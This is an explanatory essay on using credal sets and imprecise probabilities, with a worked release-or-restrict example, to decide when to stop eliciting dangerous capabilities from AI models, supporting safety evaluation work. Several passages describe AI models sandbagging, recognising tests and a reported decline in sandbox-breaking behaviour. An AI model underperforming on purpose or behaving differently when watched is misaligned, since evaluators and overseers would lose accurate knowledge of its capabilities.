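# Credal sets and imprecise probabilities for deciding when to stop AI capability elicitation

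## What does an evaluator decide when elicitation stops?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can. Developers and government institutes do it before a model is released, mostly to learn whether the model could help with something dangerous, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Asking the model one plain question is a poor test of this, so evaluators rewrite prompts, give the model tools or train it further on the task. At some point they stop, without knowing how much ability remains hidden. Decision theorists can represent this kind of uncertainty with a set of probabilities (a credal set) instead of a single number, and they have several rules for making choices with such a set. No published work appears to apply these rules to deciding when to stop elicitation, so the application here is assembled from published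 ideas. The numbers in its running example are illustrative.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual elicitation techniques. They include prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. They also include agent scaffolds, which are software that lets a model act, look at the result and try again. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, is another technique. According to research AISI cites, the gains from elicitation can be comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

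Headroom is the gap between the ability a model has shown and the ability that further elicitation could bring out. In a harmless example from *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), language models fail some questions in their original wording but get them right under at least one paraphrase. Dangerous cases involve the same kind of gap, but the stakes are higher.

It helps to divide elicitation into rounds, each a further unit of effort such as a week of a testing team's time. Each round has a cost and some chance of revealing the dangerous capability. A round that reveals nothing dangerous is a null result.

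### What a null result is worth

A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still have the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) bases its case on this asymmetry. It says that tests give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation has reached a model's full ability. It also argues that a failed attempt is not on its own strong evidence that the capability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise considers current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

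How weak the evidence is depends on the round. Write D for the proposition that the model has the dangerous capability, and p for the probability of D. Write d for the power of a round, meaning the probability that the round reveals the capability if the model has it. A model without the capability produces a null result every time. A model with it produces one with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, a null result moves the probability of D from p to

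p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p = 0.05, a null result from a round with d = 0.5 lowers p to about 0.026, while a null result from a round with d = 0.01 lowers it only to 0.0495. An evaluation report would have the same line for both rounds, saying that the team looked and found nothing.

So null results are evidence of absence, and the higher d is, the stronger that evidence is. Barnett and Thiergart's warning is best read as a claim that d is often low or unknown. AI agents face the same problem when they judge their own limits. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports 61 cases in which agents trying to exploit software vulnerabilities achieved a capability after judging it impossible, although such judgments were associated with lower success overall.

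### Standing in for people, and bounding the model

What D means, and therefore what d is, depends on who would be using the ability.

Often the evaluator stands in for people who might misuse the model, such as criminals, terrorist groups or states. A red team (testers who play the attacker) doesn't have to find everything the model could ever do, but it must be at least as good at eliciting harmful capabilities as the people it represents. Those people differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power, as AISI notes, so a round of testing may be convincing about amateurs but nearly uninformative about a state's weapons programme. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving evaluators an advantage over attackers by letting them fine-tune and use models without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears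 if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers then have roughly what the evaluators had.

The other purpose is to bound what the model itself might do in deployment, where it may behave in ways that testing did not bring out. Comparison with humans doesn't help here, because a model acting on its own may use methods that no red teamer would think of. It may also recognise a test and perform badly on purpose (sandbagging). Fine-tuning is the usual remedy, and it may work where people can supply examples of the task done well, but they can't supply examples of an attack that nobody has invented yet. Even with good examples, a model might underperform on a single strategically important task, and fine-tuning won't correct this if the test set includes that task but the training set has nothing like it.

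Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers may be able to justify assuming adequate elicitation when the concern is misuse, but that it is currently unclear how anyone could justify this for autonomous capability. The same week of null results can have a high d for misuse and a low d for autonomous capability, so a report of "five null results" means little unless the evaluator says which D they bear on.

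### Two ways to stop

"Stopping" sounds like one act and covers two. The evaluator can *release*: end the testing and let the model go out normally. Or the evaluator can *restrict*: end the testing and send the model out under safeguards that cost something. The alternative to both is to *continue* with another round. (In practice the developer usually decides about deployment, so "the evaluator" here means whoever acts on the results. Withholding the model altogether is a further possibility, which the example leaves out.)

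Anthropic has restricted a model without having found the capability. When it launched Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights. It applied the protections because, it said, it could not rule out the need for them, and it added that it might remove or adjust them if further evaluation put the model below the relevant threshold. Anthropic's policy at that time applied the stricter standard both to models that reached a threshold and to models it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

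A more recent case is even closer to the example below. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, Fable with tighter safeguards and Mythos with looser ones. After expert red teaming and automated tests, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's help with dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons) more tightly than it had for weaker models.

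Users bear much of the burden of such restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the successor Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model answers in its place. This burden can also change quickly. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after the 5.1 system card, and in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with safeguards it describes as equally robust. There are also degrees of restriction. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted version.

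### The example, with a single probability

The running example squeezes all of this into four numbers. The units are arbitrary and only the ratios matter.

| | Model has D | Model lacks D |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 |
| Each round, on top | 1 | 1 |

If a round finds the capability, the evaluator restricts.

Suppose first that no further testing is possible. Releasing has an expected loss of 1,000p and restricting has a loss of 40, so releasing is better when p is below 0.04.

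Now allow one more round, followed by release if the result is null. The round itself costs 1. With probability pd it finds the capability, and restriction costs 40. With probability p(1 − d) the model has the capability and the round misses it, at a cost of 1,000. If the model lacks the capability there is nothing more to pay. The expected cost is

1 + 40pd + 1,000p(1 − d) = 1 + p(1,000 − 960d).

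Immediate release costs 1,000p. Subtract one from the other and the round is better whenever 960pd is greater than 1, which is to say whenever

pd > 1/960, or about 0.00104.

Finding a dangerous capability reduces the loss by 960, the difference between the loss from releasing a dangerous model and the loss from restricting it. The product pd is the probability that the next round will reveal one.

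With p = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the expected loss at the outset is 50 for releasing, 40 for restricting, and 27 for running one round and then releasing. Each null result halves the odds of D, and the comparison between releasing and testing is then as follows.

| Null results so far | Probability of D | Release now | One more round, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 2.56% | 25.6 | 14.3 |
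| 2 | 1.30% | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.65% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.33% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

After five null results, the probability of D is 1 in 609. A sixth round would save about 0.79 in expectation and cost 1, so release is now the best option. It remains the best option because another null result could only lower p and make the following round worth even less. Looking one round ahead is therefore enough to decide when to stop testing and release.

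The evaluator can stop without believing that the capability is absent. The plan (up to five rounds, restriction after a find, release otherwise) has an expected cost of 8.35, made up of 4.85 for the rounds, 1.94 for restricting the models that get caught, and 1.56 for the expected damage from dangerous models that slip through. A dangerous model slips through about once in 640 times. The evaluator stops because catching these models too would cost more than the damage it would prevent.

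For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that rounds never raise a false alarm, that the safeguards remove all of the harm, and that each round has the same d, however many rounds have failed before it. The last assumption is the least plausible, since a second round often repeats ideas from the first.

### Where would p and d come from?

There is no long record of comparable models whose hidden abilities were later established, so p has to rest largely on expert judgement, and experts disagree. Anthropic reports that in the red teaming of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0 out of 4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the next version also stays below CB-2. But he described such marginal calls as a matter of "vibes", and was not convinced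 that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

A vague p has a limited effect when rounds are powerful. With d at 0.5, release becomes best after three null results if p is 0.01, and after seven if p is 0.2. Each null result halves the odds, so even a large disagreement about p adds only a few rounds.

A vague d is much worse, and d is also the harder of the two to measure. To estimate it directly, an evaluator would need models that are known to have the capability and that hide it the way a real model would. Researchers can build models that underperform by design, but it is an open question whether these resemble models that hide a capability without being built to. Anthropic, which runs such evaluations, calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced experts.

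The model's own behaviour can add to an evaluator's doubt. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic concedes this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Such suspicion doesn't show that a model is sandbagging, and Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. It also found that some of that model's weaknesses in biology persisted despite sustained effort to prompt around them, which is some reason to think they are real limits. Still, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) accepts in a worked safety case that if a model is merely able to underperform deliberately, every statement about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore uses controls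 that don't depend on capability measurements, which amounts to restricting.

In the example, the best decision depends heavily on d. If p stays at 0.05 and d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, release becomes best only after sixteen null results. Testing is still worthwhile at the outset. A single round followed by release would have an expected loss of 46.2, more than the 40 for restricting, but the full plan of up to sixteen rounds has an expected loss of only 26.5. If d falls to 0.01, the best course is to restrict at once, for an expected loss of 40. Releasing immediately would have an expected loss of 50, a round followed by release would raise it to 50.5, and further rounds would raise it more. An evaluator who can defend only the claim that d lies between 0.01 and 0.5 therefore can't use this calculation to decide whether to test, let alone when to stop.

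## How can a set of probabilities express doubt about hidden capability?

An evaluator who can't put one number on d or p may still be able to rule some numbers out. Suppose the evaluator reviews everything known about a model before the first round and concludes that only values of p from 0.01 to 0.10 are defensible, with no evidence favouring one value in that range over another. The evaluator can record this honestly by keeping the whole range, or more generally every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out. That collection is the credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion and who together represent one person's beliefs.

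A single probability has a familiar meaning in terms of betting. It is less obvious what it means to believe a range of probabilities, but Peter Walley developed a matching account for ranges in a 1991 book.

### Two prices for one ticket

Walley's theory starts from gambles, which are payoffs that depend on something uncertain. Formally, a gamble is a bounded function that assigns a real number to each possible outcome. Payoffs are in units of value, so a second unit is worth as much as the first. The simplest gamble in the running example is a ticket that pays 1 if the model has the dangerous capability D and 0 if it doesn't.

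Bruno de Finetti, who championed the betting approach to probability, assumed that a person has a single fair price for such a ticket, and would buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. He took that price to be the person's probability for D. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 because someone who declines to buy at a given price may not be willing to sell at it.

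Walley therefore lets a person have two prices. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price below which the person would always buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price above which they would always sell it. They may or may not trade at exactly these prices. For the evaluator's ticket, the two prices are 0.01 and 0.10. Between them, the person may be undecided (*Exchangeable lower previsions*, 2009).

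Being undecided is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent at 0.05 would gladly buy the ticket for 0.04, but the evaluator still has no settled reason to buy or sell at that price.

The same two prices limit the expected loss from releasing the model in the example. Release leads to a loss of 1,000 if the model has D, as if the evaluator had given away 1,000 of these tickets, so the expected loss is between 10 and 100. Restricting the model leads to a certain loss of 40. Because 40 is inside that range, the evaluator's opinion doesn't settle which option is better.

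The evaluator's buying prices determine the selling prices, and vice versa. Selling the ticket for 0.10 has the same effect as paying −0.10 for its negative, a ticket whose holder *owes* 1 if the model has D. So the upper prevision of a gamble f is minus the lower prevision of −f, a relation called conjugacy. Conjugacy also fixes the prices of the opposite ticket, which pays 1 if the model lacks D. Anyone holding both tickets is certain to receive 1, so the evaluator would pay up to 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the opposite ticket and would sell it for 0.99 or more.

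### Which prices are consistent?

Nothing so far rules out prices that guarantee a loss. Suppose the evaluator offers 0.10 for the D ticket and 0.95 for the opposite one. Together they cost 1.05 and pay exactly 1, so the evaluator loses 0.05 whatever the model can do. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the general requirement, called avoiding sure loss. No finite list of gambles, bought at the stated prices, may lose at least some fixed positive amount in every possible outcome.

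Prices can pass this test and still be inconsistent. Suppose the evaluator would pay up to 0.90 for the opposite ticket but refuses to sell the D ticket for less than 0.15. No combination of these trades is certain to lose money, but comparing the evaluator's gains and losses in the following two trades shows the inconsistency.

| | Model has D | Model lacks D |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the opposite ticket for 0.90 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
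| Sell the D ticket for 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |

The two trades are the same, so an evaluator who accepts the first has already agreed to the second. The selling price of 0.15 is therefore a mistake and must drop to 0.10 to be consistent. Walley calls this requirement coherence, which means that no combination of trades a person already accepts may commit them to a better price than the one they have stated.

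Some conflicts are harder to see. In an example of Miranda's, a contestant draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black, and the contestant will pay up to 5,000 for it. A second prize pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black, and the contestant won't sell it for less than 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 gains the contestant 5,000, 0 or −5,000 for green, red and black respectively. Selling the second for 5,000 gains 5,000, 0 or −4,000, which is never worse than buying the first. The contestant's selling price should therefore have been 5,000.

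The procedure that makes these corrections is called natural extension. It also supplies prices for gambles that nobody has priced yet. The idea is to build, out of cash and gambles that already have prices, a package that never pays more than the new gamble. The new gamble must then be worth at least as much as the package. In symbols, the lower prevision of a gamble g is the highest value of

α + λ₁P(f₁) + … + λₙP(fₙ), subject to α + λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ ≤ g in every outcome,

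where P(f) is the stated buying price of f, α is an amount of cash (possibly a debt) and the λs are non-negative quantities.

For instance, switching from release to restriction saves 960 if the model has D and loses 40 if it doesn't. Holding 1,000 D tickets and owing 40 has the same payoffs, so the evaluator can bound the value of the switch from the ticket prices without judging it directly. The switch is worth at least −40 + 1,000 × 0.01 = −30, using the buying price, and at most −40 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 60, using the selling price.

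Natural extension commits a person only to what their stated prices already imply. Other coherent prices may exist, but they would all express stronger opinions. Natural extension can't correct prices that lead to a sure loss, because no probabilities fit them.

### From prices to probabilities

Each price excludes some probabilities. Paying up to 0.01 for the D ticket makes sense only if p is at least 0.01, and selling it for anything above 0.10 makes sense only if p is at most 0.10. Every buying price gives a linear inequality on the probabilities, and *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) defines the credal set as the set of probabilities that satisfy all these inequalities. Such a set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members.

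Conversely, the lowest expected value of each gamble over a credal set gives a coherent list of buying prices. Miranda reports a one-to-one correspondence between coherent lower previsions (defined for all gambles) and closed convex sets. Evaluators can therefore work with either the prices or the set, whichever is more convenient, and the rest of the example mostly uses the set.

The lower prevision of a gamble that depends only on D is easy to calculate. If the gamble pays a when the model has D and b otherwise, its lower prevision is the smaller of 0.01a + 0.99b and 0.10a + 0.90b. Troffaes does a calculation of the same form for a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

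Credal sets often come from disagreement, and requiring them to be convex adds every value between the experts' estimates. If one expert puts p at 0.01 and another at 0.10, the set containing just those two numbers yields exactly the same prices as the whole range between them. But the added values can matter when there are three or more options, since a value like 0.05 may favour a compromise that neither expert would choose.

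A range can also mean either that there is a correct value the evaluator doesn't know, or that the evidence is too thin for there to be a correct value. The first reading suits d fairly well, because if a team could run the same round against many models known to have the capability, d would be the share of them it caught. The second seems to fit p better, since p concerns a single model that either has D or lacks it.

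### Putting p and d together

The evaluator needs p and d at once. A round can reveal D (probability pd), miss it (p(1 − d)) or face a model that lacks it (1 − p). Let p lie anywhere in [0.01, 0.10] and d anywhere in [0.01, 0.5], and allow every pairing. The resulting set of distributions over the three outcomes is closed and convex, with one corner for each combination of extreme values. (It stays convex even though p and d multiply, because a limit on d is a limit on the ratio between two of the probabilities, and that is a linear inequality.)

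Expected losses over a set like this reach their highest and lowest values at corners, so four rows are enough to bound them.

| p | d | Chance that a round reveals D | Release now | One round, then release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 100.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 53 |

Restricting costs 40 in every row. The same two ranges of evidence are therefore consistent with a round saving 47 or wasting nearly all of its cost.

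The bounds limit each quantity separately but don't determine which values go together, so allowing every pairing is a choice. Perhaps a model capable enough to have D would also be better at concealing it, so that high values of p go with low values of d. Suppose the evaluator accepted only pairs on a straight line from p = 0.01 and d = 0.5 to p = 0.10 and d = 0.01. The chance that a round reveals D would then lie between 0.001 and about 0.014, instead of between 0.0001 and 0.05, even though the ranges of p and d are the same.

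Miranda's survey has an example with the same structure. Two urns each hold one red ball, one green ball and a third ball that is red or green. If the third ball has the same colour in both urns, the chance of drawing red from the first urn and green from the second is 2/9, whichever colour it is. Without that information, the chance could be anything from 1/9 to 4/9. Someone who knew only the range of probabilities for each urn could not tell these two situations apart.

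An evaluator cannot simply declare p and d independent, because the meaning of independence is no longer clear once probabilities are imprecise, as *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) points out. One approach applies the ordinary definition to each distribution in the set. Another, epistemic independence, requires that learning about one variable would not change a person's beliefs about the other. Miranda describes several versions, including a strong one that admits every combination of the separate opinions, and warns that complete ignorance satisfies it too. So an evaluator who allows every pairing of p and d has no information about how they are related, which is different from having found that they are unrelated. The running example keeps all the pairs for that reason.

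A second round adds another gap of this kind. Let d be exactly 0.5 for each of two rounds. If the rounds are independent, both miss a dangerous model with probability 0.25, which is what the single-probability calculation assumed. But if the second round repeats the first, both miss with probability 0.5, and if each catches precisely the models that the other misses, the probability is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule for two events X and Y with known probabilities:

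max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min{p(X), p(Y)}.

Anyone who picks one value within those limits is assuming a relationship that the evidence doesn't contain.

### Why not put a distribution over p?

If p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10, many statisticians would instead put a probability distribution over that range. Only the mean of that distribution would then affect the choice between release and restriction. The expected loss from release is 1,000p, so averaging over the distribution gives 1,000 times the mean of p. A wide distribution and a narrow one with the same mean therefore lead to the same decision, even though they express different amounts of doubt.

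The mean then depends on what counts as an even spread. A uniform distribution over the range has a mean of 0.055, so release would have an expected loss of 55 and the evaluator should restrict. A distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.01 to 0.02 gets as much weight as 0.05 to 0.10, has a mean of about 0.039. Release would have an expected loss of about 39, so the evaluator should release. Both distributions are reasonable ways to be neutral between values of p, but they lead to opposite decisions.

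*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in defence of indeterminate beliefs, illustrates this old difficulty with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/2 to a side shorter than 1/2, while someone who spreads it evenly over the possible face areas gives the same outcome a probability of 1/4.

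A distribution over d expresses a little more of the doubt than a single value does. The chance that a dangerous model survives n rounds is the average of (1 − d)ⁿ, which depends on the distribution's shape as well as its mean. If d is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, a dangerous model survives two rounds with probability 0.62, compared with 0.56 if d is fixed at the mean of 0.255. But each testing plan still has a single expected loss, and the evaluator has no better grounds for choosing the shape than for choosing the mean.

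### Does the evidence ever justify one number?

A precise Bayesian, who thinks rational beliefs always take the form of a single probability distribution, can answer that the evaluator still has to either release the model or restrict it. If restriction carries a loss of 40, an evaluator who releases the model is acting as if p were below 0.04, and one who restricts it is acting as if p were above that. On this view, the range only postpones an estimate the evaluator will have to make anyway, so it is better to make it openly and revise it as results come in.

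The usual reply is that a forced choice doesn't reveal what the evidence supported. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argued that naming 0.8 because one must name something gives nobody a reason to believe 0.8, and called the demand for a number "false precision". In the running example, 0.039 and 0.055 lead to opposite decisions. Without a track record of comparable models, nothing in the evidence tells them apart, so a report that puts p at 0.055 claims evidence that nobody has. James Joyce, another philosopher, makes the positive case in a passage quoted by Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*: imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". (A credence is a degree of belief.)

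Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 1/2, but the first has much more evidence for that number. A precise Bayesian can express this difference by noting that one more toss would hardly change the first person's estimate but would change the second's a good deal. This accounts well for how each person would learn, but it is less help with a decision due today, which depends only on the current estimate.

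Many people seem to treat the two situations differently when they bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability for blue makes both choices maximise expected value, but a range from 0 to 2/3 can explain both. How people bet is weak evidence about what is rational, and some experiments suggest this pattern is less common than researchers once thought.

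Elga argued against imprecise probabilities by considering people who make decisions one after another, as an evaluator does. He used a coin of unknown bias, but the two tickets make the same point. Someone offers the evaluator the D ticket for 0.05 and then, whether or not the evaluator buys it, the opposite ticket for 0.94. The evaluator is undecided at both prices, so refusing each ticket seems permissible. Yet the two tickets together cost 0.99 and are certain to pay 1. Elga argued that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both, and concluded that rational people have sharp probabilities.

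Other philosophers then pointed to a rule that does forbid it, and according to the encyclopedia, Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues in reply that his assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong. Walley's theory avoids the problem if the tickets are offered as a bundle, because it allows a bundle to be worth more than the sum of its parts. Here the evaluator would pay up to 0.01 and 0.90 for the tickets separately but up to 1 for the pair. The loss comes from judging each offer in isolation. That is a good reason to plan a series of rounds as a whole, but it doesn't help with choosing between 0.039 and 0.055.

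Critics also ask why the range should stop at 0.01 and not at 0.008. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that they are still less arbitrary than a single number. This is true in the example, up to a point. Moving the lower end to 0.008 doesn't change how release compares with restriction, because 0.04 stays inside the range, whereas moving a point estimate from 0.039 to 0.041 reverses the decision. If an endpoint were near 0.04, a similarly small move could change the comparison for the range too.

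Another argument for precise probabilities is that skilled forecasters who give them for geopolitical events do much better than chance. *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that nobody knows how far this skill carries over to unfamiliar questions. This doubt also applies to hidden capability, because an evaluator who judges that a model lacks D may never learn whether that was right, while geopolitical forecasters soon do.

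The most awkward problem with imprecise probabilities is how to score them. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and a strictly proper rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no rule with a single numerical score can do this for imprecise probabilities. A company could therefore reward evaluators for honest point forecasts, but it has no equally good way to reward honest ranges. A range as wide as 0.01 to 0.10 is also hard to prove wrong. Researchers have proposed weaker properties that a scoring rule for ranges can satisfy, but they have not settled on a replacement.

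*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) cites Jennifer Carr's view that a person may hold a precise credence even when the evidence is imprecise. An evaluator who agrees can take a middle position and still use the range as a check, by working out the decision at both ends. If both ends give the same decision, the exact number doesn't matter. If they differ, as they do here, the evaluator should report that the decision came from the choice of number and not from the tests.

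### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a related set of tools. The paper is about AI catastrophes in general, not elicitation, but the difficulty is similar. Experts are mostly ignorant about the matter and have little data, and a single probability hides this.

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with only three visible faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything. One face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour of rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Two faces certainly don't, so Plausibility, his term for what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 4/6. Since one of the three visible faces has a star, a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

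He writes such an opinion as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For the evaluator's range for p, it would be [0.01, 0.90, 0.09]. This gives a Belief of 0.01 and a Plausibility of 0.10, which equal the ticket's lower and upper previsions.

To get a single probability from a triplet, Lohn divides the first entry by the sum of the first two. This gives 1/3 for the die and 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, for the evaluator. The evaluator's figure would favour release over restriction, while the midpoint of the same range would favour restriction. Using Lohn's formula amounts to assuming that the unseen faces resemble the visible ones. That may be a fair guess for a die, but in elicitation the evaluator doesn't know whether undiscovered abilities resemble the discovered ones.

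The triplets are more useful for locating disagreements. In one study, a group sceptical of AI risk put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001, and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same Belief, 0.0005. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would differ only about the evidence against catastrophe. He recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is. Evaluators could ask the same questions about D. Two experts might agree that there is no evidence for the capability but disagree entirely about how much a string of null results counts against it.

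Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. Miranda explains that a single person's Belief function is a coherent lower probability, so it fits within Walley's theory. The departure from that theory arises when several sources are combined with Dempster's rule, the standard method. This rule multiplies the sources' certainties, discards the part where they contradict each other and scales up the rest. Walley accepted it only under additional assumptions about how the sources are related.

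In Lohn's example, the results depend heavily on such assumptions. Two experts are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.32 and the combined Plausibility is 1. If they instead represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both. Yager's alternative rule, which counts contradiction as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming and says that no method is always right.

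A credal set that kept both opinions, read as probabilities, would run from 0.15 to 0.20, well above the 0.042 from Dempster's rule. The low figure makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against a catastrophe, since two independent reasons for doubt are stronger than one. But experts who judge a model after reading the same test results don't have separate evidence, so Dempster's rule would count the same null results twice.

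## What does the evidence say about headroom and the power of elicitation?

The ranges in the running example, 0.01 to 0.10 for p and 0.01 to 0.5 for d, are illustrative. Researchers have measured several things close to p and d, but nothing that matches either exactly.

### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

AISI compares elicitation to using five to twenty times more training compute, but doesn't name the research behind the comparison. The likely source is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023), a survey whose headline figures are also five and twenty.

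To compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, the survey converted every improvement into training compute. It defined the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model without the technique to match the score of a model with it. Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On maths and factual questions it outscored GPT-3, which had taken about twenty times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

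Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They used other people's published scores, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain, and they didn't have high confidence in the individual estimates. They concluded that most of the techniques gave a gain of *more than* 5 and some gave *more than* 20. AISI's wording turns this into a range that ends at 20, which the survey doesn't support. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two maths benchmarks. But the gains were often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill and none on many other language benchmarks. The survey also covers techniques whose inventors reported success, so it can't show how often a new attempt at elicitation achieves nothing.

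The figure is also old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023. One of them was asking the model to think step by step, which reasoning models now do unprompted. So the survey measured how much better a well-equipped model of that period performed than a bare one. An evaluator in 2026 wants to know how much more improvement is possible after a competent team has used the standard techniques, and that could be much less.

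Headroom could also grow after release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency every year. If that pace held for a fixed model, other people's improvements would make it nine times as efficient after two years. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training in the 2023 survey, so many people could afford to do it.

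None of this bounds p, because an evaluator can't infer where the dangerous threshold lies from a gain in compute. Suppose a model's demonstrated ability falls short of the threshold by a factor of ten in training compute. A fivefold gain would leave it below the threshold, while a twentyfold gain would take it past. The evaluator would need to know the distance to the threshold as well as the headroom, and that distance is usually a matter of opinion.

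### Agents that keep working after they stop

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* provides more direct evidence about natural headroom, meaning ability that no researcher hid on purpose. Its agents attempted 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, each scored out of 16 for the capabilities an agent could prove it had achieved. Each run was limited to 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model, but agents that were free to stop rarely reached the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped early in 97% of its runs, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in 93%.

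The researchers then ran the same models again and automatically prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. The average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Scores improved after the first stop in 46% of DeepSeek's longer runs and 54% of MiMo's. Most of the improvement came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

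The curve flattened because one method of elicitation was exhausted, and the models still had headroom. When the researchers changed how the agents summarised their earlier work, the same models did better within the same 2,000 turns. On the 21 easier tasks, DeepSeek's average rose from 5.95 to 6.65 and MiMo's from 6.38 to 7.62.

These numbers give an upper limit on the power of a round that ends when the agent gives up. Over three attempts at each of the 21 tasks, MiMo proved 32.4% of the possible capabilities when it could stop freely and 67.0% under the best method. At least 67.0% was therefore within its reach, so the runs it could stop freely revealed at most 48% of what it could do (32.4 divided by 67.0). The same limit for DeepSeek is 49%.

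At the top of the scale, which matters most for safety, the ordinary runs did worse. The best method brought DeepSeek to the highest capability on two tasks and MiMo on five. In the ordinary runs, where the agents could stop freely, neither model reached it on any task, so these runs missed all seven cases in which a model had the ability. If the cases were independent and d were 0.35, seven misses would happen about one time in twenty. A much lower d, including zero, fits the result better.

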